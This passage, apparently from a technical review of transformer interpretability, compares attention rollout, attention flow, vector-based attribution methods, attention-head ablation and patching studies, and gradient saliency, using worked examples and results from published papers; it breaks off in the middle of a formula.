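Rollout's assumption that the residual connection always contributes half is the easiest to check. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) took each position's vector after attention, the residual connection and the rescaling that follows. They split it into a part from the position itself and a part from all other positions, and compared the lengths of the two parts. In the base version of BERT, the other positions' part averaged 18.8% of the combined length, compared with the 48.6% that rollout's formula implies. The figure ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%. It averaged 37% in a very small BERT and 15% in the large one, so no constant fits every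 case.

In the two-layer example, the constant decides which word wins.

| Share given to the residual connection | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5, as in rollout | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.812, the average for BERT base | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Word 2 overtakes word 3 once the residual share exceeds 0.625. With the share that Kobayashi and colleagues measured, the combined map agrees with layer 2.

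Abnar and Zuidema average the heads in each layer "for simplicity". Multiplying two averaged maps gives the same result as multiplying the maps of every pair of heads, one from each layer, and averaging the products. With 12 heads per layer, all 144 pairs get equal weight. But a head in the upper layer may respond only to the output of one head in the lower layer. Rollout gives that connection the same weight as the 11 that the upper head does not use.

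Rollout also ignores the value vectors, so it counts attention to a position even when that position contributes almost nothing. If position 2 were an attention sink, as [SEP] often is in BERT, the output position would receive almost no information from it, but rollout would still divide 0.4 between word 2 and word 3.

The feed-forward networks move no information between positions, but they can amplify or erase what a position has received from others. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) gives some evidence that they matter. In its tests, BERT had to fill gaps such as the one in "Jeffrey has not passed … museums", where "museums" decides between "this" and "these". By Kobayashi and colleagues' measure, which stops before the feed-forward network, BERT seemed to hardly use the deciding word. The paper's own method sets one position's value vectors to zero, keeps the attention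 weights, recomputes the whole layer, including the feed-forward network, and measures how much the direction of the output state changes. By that measure, BERT relied on the deciding word much more. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the feed-forward network may not explain the whole difference.

Finally, the rollout formula includes no term for the model's output, so it gives the same map whichever class one wants to explain, as Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. For a review that praises the plot and calls the acting dreadful, the explanations of "positive" and "negative" would be identical. The map also has no negative entries, so two contributions that cancel out can both look important.

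### Rows that become alike

Multiplying many layers causes a further problem. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, trained small transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's ages from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, with one token for each measurement. They averaged the rollout matrices over the test set and calculated the Dobrushin coefficient, which is the largest total variation distance between any two rows:

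κ(R) = ½ maxᵢₖ Σⱼ |Rᵢⱼ − Rₖⱼ|

The coefficient is 1 if at least one pair of output positions draws on entirely different inputs, and 0 if all rows are the same. The last column of the table shows what the coefficient would be if it started at 1 and every layer halved it.

| Layers | Measured coefficient | Halving in every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.0078 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 |
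| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 |

The deeper models predicted age about as well as the shallow ones, so the trend does not come from worse models.

If all positions in a layer attended in exactly the same way, two rows of the rollout matrix could differ only through the residual term, and each layer would multiply that difference by 0.5. The measured coefficients are close to this value, so the halving comes largely from rollout's constant residual weight. With a residual share of 0.812, the same calculation leaves a difference of 0.08 after 12 layers, compared with 0.0002 for rollout.

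The contraction removes differences between output positions in a deep rollout map, but the row they end up sharing isn't necessarily flat and can even put everything on one input. Biccari and colleagues found that the shared row was uneven in their trained models and nearly flat in untrained ones. Rollout can therefore still rank the inputs, but the ranking is nearly the same for every output position. In a deep text classifier that behaved like this, the [CLS] row would be almost the same as the row for a comma. In a model that labels each word separately, rollout could no longer show that two labels depend on different words.

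It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, because Biccari and colleagues tested only small models on tables of measurements. They also note that their theoretical bound alone does not guarantee that the coefficient falls with depth. Averaging over the test set may also have hidden larger differences between rows on single inputs.

The problem is worse in models that generate text, because each position attends only to itself and to earlier positions. The first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it in one layer stays there in all the layers below. Even if every position spreads its attention evenly over the positions it can attend to, rollout gives the first token more than 99.9% of the last position's row in a 40-layer model with a text of 100 tokens. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias towards early tokens and recommend correcting for the number of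 positions that each token can attend to.

### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same weights, including the residual half, but treats each one as the capacity of a pipe. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and paths that share a pipe split its capacity. A word's score is the largest amount that can flow between the output position and that word.

In the two-layer example, word 2 scores 0.4, the capacity of the pipe from the output position to position 2. Word 3 scores 0.5, because it can receive the same 0.4 through position 2 and another 0.1 directly. The algorithm calculates each score separately, so both scores include the same 0.4. The output position scores 0.5, which brings the total to 1.4.

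Attention flow tends to highlight a group of words without separating them clearly. Abnar and Zuidema found that its scores matched the effects of changing the input more closely than rollout's did, and they suggest that rollout's stricter proportions have no benefit when the assumptions behind them are so rough. Attention flow is also slow. Doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by about 16, compared with 4 for rollout, so Chefer and colleagues left attention flow out of their experiments.

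### Shapley values of the wrong game

Attention flow owes some of its reputation to a proof. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a payoff among players who achieve it together. Each player receives the average amount that they add when the players join one at a time, over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

Here S is the set of players who joined before player i, and v(S) is the payoff they achieve without the others. This way of dividing the payoff is the only one that meets a short list of fairness conditions. For example, players who always add the same amount receive the same share, and a player who never adds anything receives nothing.

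To explain a model's verdict, one can treat the words as players and the probability of the verdict as the payoff. In the earlier review, "dreadful" and "tedious" were each enough for a negative verdict. If the neutral words stay in place, adding either of these two words first raises the probability by 47.9 percentage points, and adding the other raises it by another 0.2. Each therefore has a Shapley value of about 24 points, although deleting either one alone makes almost no difference. The drawback is the amount of computation, since the number of word sets doubles with every added word.

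Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, set out to prove that attention flow gives Shapley values without that computation. In their game, the players are positions in one layer, such as the input words, and the payoff of a set of positions is the amount of attention flow that passes through them, regardless of the model's prediction. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that the total flow reflects the model's confidence, but this cannot be true of a classifier if the flow starts only at [CLS]. The weights in every row sum to 1, so the total flow is always 1, whether the model gives its prediction a probability of 51% or 99%.

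The proof also has a gap. It assumes that blocking one position leaves the flow through the others in its layer unchanged. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, object that positions in the same layer can compete for capacity elsewhere in the network. Words 2 and 3 do this in the two-layer example. Word 2 adds 0.4 to the flow if it joins first, but nothing if word 3 is already there. If one recalculates the largest flow for every set of words, the Shapley values are 0.2 for word 2 and 0.3 for word 3. (That these equal the rollout shares is a coincidence.)

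Ethayarajh and Jurafsky calculate the flow only once, for the whole network, and score each position by the amount that passes through it. But in *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) show that many flows can reach the same maximum. In the example, the 0.4 that arrives at position 2 can go to word 2, to word 3 or partly to each, so word 2's score can be anything from 0 to 0.4. They add a term that penalises flows close to zero or to a pipe's capacity, which leaves a single best flow, though a different penalty could lead to a different split.

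Metzger and colleagues repair the proof by calculating a separate maximum for each word and defining the payoff of a set as the sum of its members' scores. The result is trivial, as they say, because a word always adds its own score when it joins a set, so that score is its Shapley value. By the same argument, random numbers would also be Shapley values. So would rollout scores, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had said that rollout could not produce Shapley values. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's own proof uses the same kind of payoff.

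The fairness conditions only ensure that the payoff is divided fairly, so how well the scores explain the model depends on the payoff. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky overlook this when they suggest that if a token has flow in one layer and none in the next, the model must have extracted all the token's information about the label by then. Having no flow shows that the token adds nothing to the flow, but it doesn't show whether the model has extracted that information.

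### From weights to vectors

Several later methods replace the attention weights with measurements that include the vectors. ALTI, which Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, introduced, builds on Kobayashi and colleagues' decomposition. If y is a position's vector after the attention step and tⱼ is the part of it that comes from position j, that position's contribution is proportional to

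max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − tⱼ‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A part counts for more the closer it lies to the result. Unlike length, this takes direction into account, and it is less sensitive to the few coordinates that have extremely large values in many transformers.

Suppose y = (4, 0) is the sum of (4, 3) and (0, −3). Measured by length, the two parts contribute 62.5% and 37.5%. ALTI gives the first part everything and the second nothing, because the second is too far from y. This is sensible as a measure of which part resembles the result, but the second part still affects the result, which would have been (4, 3) without it.

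ALTI then multiplies its matrices across layers, as rollout does. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (*DecompX*, 2023) consider this the most serious weakness of such methods, because each contribution is reduced to a single number before the next layer uses it. Suppose a head copies a vector from "dreadful" into another position, and a head in the next layer multiplies that particular vector by zero. ALTI and rollout would multiply two positive numbers and assign "dreadful" a share of the output, although nothing from it got through.

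DecompX avoids this by carrying whole vectors upwards. It splits every hidden state into one vector for each input token:

xᵢ = Σₖ xᵢ﹐ₖ

Here xᵢ﹐ₖ is the part of the state at position i that comes from token k. Each part goes through the value and output matrices, the residual connections, the feed-forward networks and finally the classifier. This gives each token a positive or negative score for each class, and the scores for a class add up to its logit. The method meets most of the objections to rollout because it includes the actual effect of each head, calculates the residual share from the vectors, and gives evidence against a class a negative score.

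DecompX still uses some arbitrary rules, because parts of the network don't divide neatly among tokens. The model adds bias vectors that belong to no token, and DecompX divides them according to how strongly each token's part aligns with them. DecompX also replaces the nonlinear function in the feed-forward networks with a straight line from the origin to the point the network reached, and applies the same slope to every token's part.

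Suppose a unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If one word contributes 2 and another −3, the input is −1 and the output is 0. The line DecompX uses, from the origin to that point, is flat, so both words score 0. But without the second word, the output would have been 2, so DecompX gives the second word no credit for suppressing the first. It also keeps the attention weights fixed, so a word that acts only by changing where a head attends gets no credit either. In both cases the scores still add up to the correct total, so a correct total is weak evidence that the credit was divided correctly.

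### Explaining one class

Chefer and colleagues keep the multiplication but make it depend on the output. They use relevance propagation, which starts with a relevance of 1 at the chosen class and passes it backwards through the network. Each operation divides the relevance it receives among its inputs, roughly in proportion to what they contributed, and keeps the total the same.

Residual connections make it unstable to divide relevance in proportion to each input's contribution. If a connection adds 101 and −100, the proportional rule splits an incoming relevance of 1 into 101 and −100. These still add up to 1, but each is far larger than the relevance being split, and they can grow further in the layers below. Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the two sides so that neither side's total exceeds the incoming relevance.

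Once every attention weight has a relevance, they multiply it by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, set negative products to zero and average over the heads. The matrix for each layer is

Ā = I + average over heads of (gradient × relevance)⁺

where ⁺ means that only positive values remain. Multiplying these matrices gives the final map. Heads that hardly affect the chosen class now count for little, and different classes get different maps. But evidence against the class disappears, whereas DecompX keeps it.

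Chefer and colleagues also drop rollout's rescaling of the rows to sum to 1, so the relative weight of the residual connection depends on the size of the other entries. If those entries are around 0.01, a path that moves between positions once counts for 0.01, and one that moves twice counts for 0.0001. Multiplying the layers' maps then gives almost the same result as adding them, and the longer paths that rollout was designed to trace contribute almost nothing.

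Azarkhalili and Libbrecht make a similar change to attention flow. One version of their method uses the positive part of weight times gradient as the capacity of each pipe. On all five of their datasets, masking the words this version ranked highest changed the predictions more than masking the words plain attention flow ranked highest.

*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for models that answer questions about images. For each word that the model generates, the method applies the model's output matrix to the hidden state in every layer, as if that layer were the last, and calculates how the word's score depends on the attention to each part of the image. It then explicitly sums the results over layers and heads, giving more weight to heads that respond more strongly to the image than to the text. This avoids the contraction because it doesn't multiply attention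 matrices. However, it treats each image position as the same patch in every layer, and the original reason for combining the maps was to avoid that simplification.

### Choosing a rule instead of a map

If a researcher commits to one formula beforehand, combining the layers stops them from searching 1,600 attention maps for the one that fits best. But most of the arbitrariness remains, because the researcher still has to choose the formula. Even in the two-layer example, which has only two maps, changing the residual share from 0.812 to 0.5 puts word 3 first instead of word 2. A researcher who tries several formulas and publishes the most convincing heatmap has as much freedom as one who picks from the individual maps.

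Combining maps can still involve choosing which layers to include. Im and colleagues multiply only the attention maps from layers 7 to 12 of their image classifier. Starting at layer 7 assumes that each state entering that layer still represents its own patch, although the first six layers have already mixed the states.

Still, putting the choice in the formula is better, because some parts of the formula can be checked against the model. Kobayashi and colleagues showed that a fixed weight of one half is wrong for BERT, and anyone can check whether a method's scores add up to the model's output. Other parts can't be checked because there is nothing to measure. When one word suppresses another, or either of two words is sufficient on its own, the model determines their joint effect but not how to divide it between them. Methods that agree on everything measurable can therefore still rank the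 words differently. Finding out what the model would do without a particular word or head requires removing it and running the model again.

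## Finding the heads that matter by intervention

The effect of removing a head depends partly on what takes the place of its output.

### What to put in a head's place

Each method below overwrites one quantity, recomputes everything downstream and compares the new output with the old one.

| Method | What the researcher overwrites | What goes in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A head's output | Zeros |
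| Mean ablation | A head's output | Its average over a set of texts |
| Activation patching | A head's output | Its output on another input |
| Attention blocking | The weight between two positions | Zero, with the other weights rescaled |

Suppose a head adds 2.5 to the score for "negative" on a review that contains "dreadful", 2 on an average review, and 1 on a copy of this review that replaces "dreadful" with "decent". If later layers simply pass the change on, zero ablation lowers the score by 2.5, which includes what the head adds to every review. Mean ablation lowers it by 0.5, which is only what is unusual about this review. Patching from the copy lowers it by 1.5, which is what depends on the swapped word.

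Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found zero ablation noisy in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads. They suspect this is because later parts of the network rely on a head's average output as a constant. Mean ablation preserves that constant but requires choosing which texts to average over. Their task used sentences that repeat a name, and averaging over those would have preserved the signal that a name was repeated, so they averaged over sentences with three different names.

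*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses "mean ablation" for a different operation, which replaces a head's attention weights with equal weights over all the positions it can attend to. This leaves the value vectors in place, so it would not affect a head that already attended evenly, even if that head's output was important.

*Back to the Question* (2026) blocks attention from one position to another by setting the mask added to that pair's score to minus infinity. Softmax then gives the pair a weight of exactly zero and divides all the attention among the other positions. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) used blocking to find where GPT-2 and GPT-J move information about the subject of a factual statement to the last position. Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability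 of the prediction by up to 60%.

Blocking attention can also harm performance without cutting off useful information. In *Lost in the Middle* (2025), disrupting GPT-2 small's attention to one position in a list harmed recall of that item and its neighbours. Disrupting attention to the first token harmed recall of the whole list, probably because this token was the attention sink and the attention it normally received went to other positions. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) therefore compares the effect of blocking each connection with the effect of blocking other kinds of connection in the same layers.

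### Models with heads to spare

In 2019, two groups removed heads from translation models and found that the models could do without many of them. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, set the output of one head at a time to zero, without retraining. An English–French model had 96 heads in its encoder and a BLEU score of 36.05. Removing a head changed that score significantly for only eight of the 96, and for four of those eight the score improved. With a threshold of p < 0.01, about one of the 96 tests would be significant by chance.

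Most layers also worked with only their best head. The clear exception was the decoder's last layer of attention to the source sentence, where keeping only one head lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points.

Michel and colleagues then removed progressively more heads from the whole network, starting with those whose output affected the loss least, as estimated from the gradient. They could remove 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply when they removed more. Ordering the heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone worked less well, an early sign that the effects of single removals do not add up.

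Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used training to choose which heads to remove. They multiplied each encoder head's output by a gate, added a penalty for open gates and continued to train the encoder. In an English–Russian model, this closed 38 of the 48 gates and lowered BLEU by only 0.15. Heads that attend to a neighbouring word or to a grammatically related one were removed last.

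The ten remaining heads could learn to do what the removed heads did during this extra training. The experiment therefore shows that ten heads are enough for a good encoder, but the original encoder may have used many more.

Voita and colleagues also estimated each head's importance by relevance propagation. Important heads usually put most of their attention weight on one token, but the most important head in the first layer did not. It tended to attend to the rarest words in the sentence, and selecting heads by how concentrated their attention was would have missed it.

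### A circuit for choosing a name

Pruning shows how many heads a model needs, but not what they do. Wang and colleagues tried to explain a single behaviour in GPT-2 small from input to output. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They measured the difference between the two names' logits (their scores before softmax). It averaged 3.56, which means odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the other.

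The search for influential heads worked backwards from the output, using a form of patching called path patching. This method replaces a head's output with its output on a sentence with different names, but only along the direct route to a chosen target, such as the logits or a later head's query. Heads in between do not respond to the change, so the method separates the head's own effect on the target from effects that pass through other heads.

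The main part of the circuit works in three steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat.
2. At the last position, other heads attend to the second "John" and change the queries of later heads so that these attend less to "John".
3. Those later heads, the name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads. Wang and colleagues checked the copying step separately by computing what a name mover would output if it attended only to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is much better evidence than a high attention weight on "Mary", because it tests what the head does with the position it attends to. The circuit still failed their hardest tests of completeness, and it does not explain the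 feed-forward networks.

### An audit of single-head ablation

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that even zero ablation is easy to get wrong. A program has to zero a head's slice before the layer's output matrix mixes the 12 heads, but existing code that Huang audited zeroed a slice of the mixed result.

Huang compared the two versions in GPT-2 small on lists such as "A B C D. A B C", where each letter stands for a common word and the model should continue with D. The effects of the 144 heads under the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and none of the five most important heads under one version was among the top five under the other.

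The audit then used the correct version and a stricter procedure. Huang ranked the heads on 100 lists and tested the top five on 100 others. Huang measured the log-probability of the right word because the model's accuracy was 99.5% and could stay high despite a large loss of confidence.

On the new lists, removing one of the five heads lowered the right word's log-probability by 0.412 on average, which for a typical list reduces its probability from about 44% to 29%. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers as the five. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind matched the chosen five. Ranking all 144 heads by effect also gave nearly the same order in both halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974).

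The five heads clearly matter for copying, but they may not be specific to it. Removing them also lowered the log-probability of correct answers to simple sums by about 0.27. Accuracy could not have revealed this drop, because the model got every sum wrong even with all its heads. The difference between the two tasks was not significant (p = 0.078), and it was weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, so they may do general work that many tasks depend on. Huang tested only zero ablation, so some of the damage may also come from giving later layers unusual input.

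### Heads chosen on one task and tested on another

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) tested whether heads chosen on artificial prompts also matter in ordinary language. The artificial prompts, given to Pythia-410M, a language model with 384 heads, contained 200 symbols, each a B or a C. Changing the proportion of Bs to Cs shifted the model's preference between two answers, such as "yes" and "no". Neither answer was correct, so the only effect to explain was the shift in preference.

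The search scored sets of heads in two ways. Zero ablation measured how much of the shift disappeared without the heads. Patching in the heads' average outputs from prompts with the opposite proportions measured how much of the shift the heads could reproduce. The search added one head at a time and tested the heads in each set together, so it could account for interactions between them.

In the language task, the model received 16 short reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and had to determine whether more of them supported one state than the other. With all its heads, the model was right 77.2% of the time.

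| Eight heads removed | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chosen on language prompts | 15.2 |
| Chosen on symbolic prompts only | 8.2 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.8 |

This is good evidence that the heads identified with symbolic prompts also influence the language task. The researchers chose the heads without using any language prompts, and removing random heads from the same layers had little effect. Li and colleagues point out that both tasks ended in "yes" or "no", so the heads may help produce the answer rather than weigh the reports.

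### Four heads and their backups

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) removed heads individually and together from a transformer with 51 million parameters. The model was trained on simple stories and on texts in which it had to recall a secret code word mentioned earlier. Xu picked out four heads in the first layer because their outputs began to vary with the text while the model was learning the recall task.

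| Heads removed | Accuracy | Attention to the code word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | |
| Head 3 | 0.831 | 0.146 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 | 0.139 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 | 0.228 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 | 0.268 |
| All four | 0.151 | |
| Four others in the layer | 0.847 | |
| All 16 in the layer | 0.129 | |

The losses from removing each of the four heads alone add up to 0.366, but removing all four together causes a loss of 0.692. Someone who tested one head at a time would have dismissed head 3 and perhaps head 6. The attention weights separate the four from the other heads in the layer, none of which had a weight above 0.062 on the code word. They are less useful for ranking the four, since heads 14 and 15 have similar weights but very different effects.

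Heads that do the same work in parallel are redundant, like the two damning words that were each enough for a negative verdict. A network can also repair itself, with a later part changing its behaviour after a head is removed. The four heads cannot repair one another, because heads in the same layer receive the same input and compute their outputs independently, but later layers may still compensate for a missing head.

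Suppose a head directly adds 2 to a word's logit, and removing it causes a later head's contribution to rise from 0.5 to 2. The logit then falls by only 0.5, so ablation makes the first head look a quarter as important as it was in the original run.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how much each layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model directly adds to the logit of the predicted token. They compared this with how much the logit falls when they replace that layer's output with its output from another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, though they had expected it to be at least as large. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the replacement, and some feed-forward networks that normally lower the token's logit lowered it less.

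The model was never trained with random parts switched off, so it had not learned to compensate from that kind of training. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for single heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens. The model partly compensated for the removal of many heads in later layers, but a small loss usually remained. GPT-2's name circuit also includes backup heads, which start to copy the right name only when the usual name-mover heads are missing.

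A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a head contributed nothing. As with pre-empted causes, the remedy is to measure the head's direct contribution, or to remove the head while holding the later heads at their original outputs.

Xu also trained the model from five other seeds and found a different set of heads each time. In one of these models, removing four heads from the last two layers lowered accuracy from 0.526 to 0.273. Removing first-layer heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 lowered it to 0.251, and Xu concludes that both models use these heads. This is doubtful, because heads with the same number in models trained from different seeds don't correspond to each other. The results for this model also include no control with other first-layer heads, so removing any four of them might have lowered accuracy as much.

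### Learning how far to trust each head

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use ablations to decide how much each attention map should count. Their method, AT2, gives every head h in a language model one coefficient θₕ. The score of a piece of text s is

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ Aₕ(s)

where Aₕ(s) is the total attention that head h gives to the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the response. Averaging all the maps is the special case in which every θₕ is the same.

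1. Collect 2,000 prompts and the model's responses to them.
2. For each one, hide a random half of the tokens by blocking attention to them in every layer and head, and record the probability of a sentence in the response. Repeat this 32 times.
3. Adjust the coefficients until the summed scores of the visible tokens correlate as closely as possible with the recorded probabilities, converted to log-odds.
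4. For a new prompt, multiply the attention weights by the learned coefficients. This step needs no ablation.

Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of a single run. Hiding half the tokens also accounts for some redundancy, such as when either of two words is enough on its own, because about a quarter of the runs hide both words and show their joint effect.

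Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the top-ranked pieces of text and by predicting the effects of new random removals. AT2 beat average attention and gradients in both tests. It did about as well as fitting separate scores to each response, which takes at least 32 runs per response. The coefficients also worked on types of question not in the training data. Dropping low-scoring passages improved the model's answers to questions that require combining facts from two passages.

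This is the most principled way so far to choose which attention map to read, if the aim is to predict the effect of removing part of the input. It does not support a general rule about layers, because the large coefficients were mostly in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but were spread across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and a small DeepSeek model.

A head can have a large coefficient without affecting the output. If one head uses the code word and another only attends to it, both attention maps predict the effect of hiding the word, and training may give the large coefficient to either one. The method scores text, so finding the important heads still requires removing heads.

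The scores are also additive, so they cannot show that one word matters only in the presence of another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that when "cat" and "dog" are both likely next words, the model probably attends to evidence for both, and the weights do not separate evidence for the word it produces from evidence for the other.

### Why a head attends where it does

Removing a head does not show why it attended to one position rather than another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method for explaining this and applied it to Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first approximate each hidden state as a sum of features, which are learned directions that tend to match recognisable concepts.

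If features uₘ have strengths aₘ at the position being updated, and features vₙ have strengths bₙ at the position it may attend to, the score before softmax is

score = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ bₙ (uₘᵀ W vₙ) + remaining terms

Here W combines the head's query and key matrices, and the remaining terms cover biases and anything the features don't capture. Each pair of features adds some amount to the score. A pair that adds 2 multiplies the position's weight relative to any other position's by e², or about 7.4.

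One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". A heatmap could show that heads attend to "Sally", but not why. The decomposition showed that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues then removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only from the keys of selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

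To select the heads, they calculated how much each one contributes to the link between a feature at one position and a feature at another in the next layer. This contribution is the product of weight, vector and relevant direction described earlier, with the second feature giving the direction. They had to alter 3 to 10% of the model's heads to change the answer. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that other heads had been compensating.

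In another prompt, the model had to say whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads moved their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

These interventions make the explanations much more convincing than a list of matching features. However, the method explains attention scores, while the weights also depend on the scores of all the other positions. A head may attend to "Sally" mainly because the other positions have low scores, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. In a multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues also could not trace how the model recognised the right answer, because the features did not capture part of the hidden states.

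### How far this settles the choice

Interventions can justify choosing a head, but only for a specified behaviour. Li and colleagues chose heads for the model's preference between "various" and "successful", and tested them on "cat" and "dog". Removing these heads eliminated 38% of the shift, while removing heads chosen on the new pair eliminated 64%. The order of the symbols also mattered. One head accounted for about 91% of the shift when all the Bs came first, but 12 heads accounted for only 66% when all the Cs came first.

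The result also depends on what replaces the heads' outputs. Li and colleagues tried eight replacements. Under the least favourable one, the heads chosen for one ordering still accounted for 81% of the shift, but those chosen for another accounted for only 52%. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), one type of intervention suggested that attention mattered little for factual recall in Qwen and DeepSeek models, but knocking out their early attention layers greatly reduced recall.

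Different ways of ranking heads can disagree even for a fixed model and dataset. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) ranked the heads of a malicious-prompt classifier by their push towards a class, by their share of the hidden state and by a combination of the two, then removed the top six heads under each ranking. Removal hurt the classifier most under the combined ranking when the heads were chosen on correctly detected attacks, and under the push ranking when they were chosen on correctly accepted prompts. But F1 fell by only 0.007 to 0.015 in all cases, and without a comparison with removing random heads, it is hard to say whether any of the rankings found important ones.

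A head can also behave very differently on broad data than on a narrow dataset, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread page on HeadVis, a tool for examining heads. The label "name mover" therefore describes what a head does in sentences like the one about Mary and John, and may not apply in other texts.

An attention map can be misleading even when the head affects the model's answer. GPT-2's name circuit includes two heads that attend to "Mary" much as the name movers do, but lower the logit of "Mary". Their maps would suggest that they raise it, and only their outputs show the opposite. The maps of the heads that attend to the second "John" are also misleading, because those heads help the model to answer "Mary".

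Li and colleagues measured how much of a head's effect its attention map explains. They patched in either the weights or the vectors from prompts with the opposite proportions, and scored how well each reproduced the shift, with 1 for a perfect match. In three of the four orderings, the vectors scored 0.85 to 0.92 and the weights 0.12 to 0.35. In the fourth, the weights did slightly better, at 0.72 against 0.61. For most of these heads, comparing the two prompts' attention maps would therefore miss most of what changed the answer.

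## How attention compares with other ways of ranking inputs

Most people who look at an attention heatmap want to know which words mattered, not which heads. Bastings and Filippova argue that they should not use attention for this. Papers in the debate often don't say who an explanation is for, but the implied user is usually a model developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. The goal is usually to find the inputs that mattered most for a prediction, and saliency methods do this directly by scoring each input by its effect on the output.

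Bastings and Filippova (2020) see no argument for using attention to show a model developer which inputs matter most to a prediction. An attention weight describes one step of the computation, whereas a saliency score usually covers the whole path from the input words to the output. Attention is easy to extract, but so is a gradient, which takes one line of code and one backward pass. They also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients as the standard could use them as the explanation.

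### Three saliency formulas

Let f(x) be the model's output for one class, xᵢ the input vector of word i, and ∇ᵢf the gradient of the output with respect to that vector. Three common scores for word i are:

gradient times input = ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ

integrated gradients = (average of ∇ᵢf on the straight line from b to x) · (xᵢ − bᵢ)

deletion = f(x) − f(x without word i)

The gradient alone measures how sensitive the output is to a word's vector, and multiplying the gradient by that vector estimates what the word contributed. Integrated gradients start from a baseline, such as a row of mask tokens, and average the gradient over many steps towards the real input. Deletion needs one run of the model for the full text and one more for each word.

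The scores can differ for the review in which either "dreadful" or "tedious" is enough for a negative verdict. Let the output be f = min(1, a + b), where a and b go from 0 (word absent) to 1 (word present). When both words are present, gradient times input and deletion each give both words 0. Integrated gradients give each word 0.5, because the output rises over the first half of the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and then stays flat. But if the baseline contained "tedious", integrated gradients would give both words 0.

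Bastings and Filippova don't endorse any one method, and they accept that some saliency methods are unreliable. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) describes a language model that had to write a Japan itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. The plain gradient gave its strongest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", which had little to do with the failure under study. But across 60 failures, perturbing the inputs that the gradient ranked highest fixed 96.7%, compared with 100% for two methods that propagate relevance backwards.

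A list of scores also leaves out how words work together. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives a fact-checking example in which "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence. Highlighting the name doesn't show that the match matters. Attention weights refer to pairs of positions, but a large weight between the two names would not prove that the model used the match.

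### The methods in a one-layer model

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived what several methods compute in a simple classifier. It has one attention layer and a linear output layer, with no residual connections or feed-forward network. With a single head, the output is a weighted average of word scores, f = Σ αₜsₜ, as in the recurrent classifiers, except that αₜ is now the weight that [CLS] gives to word t. From their formula for the gradient, gradient times input works out as

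αₜ[sₜ + (sₜ − f)mₜ]

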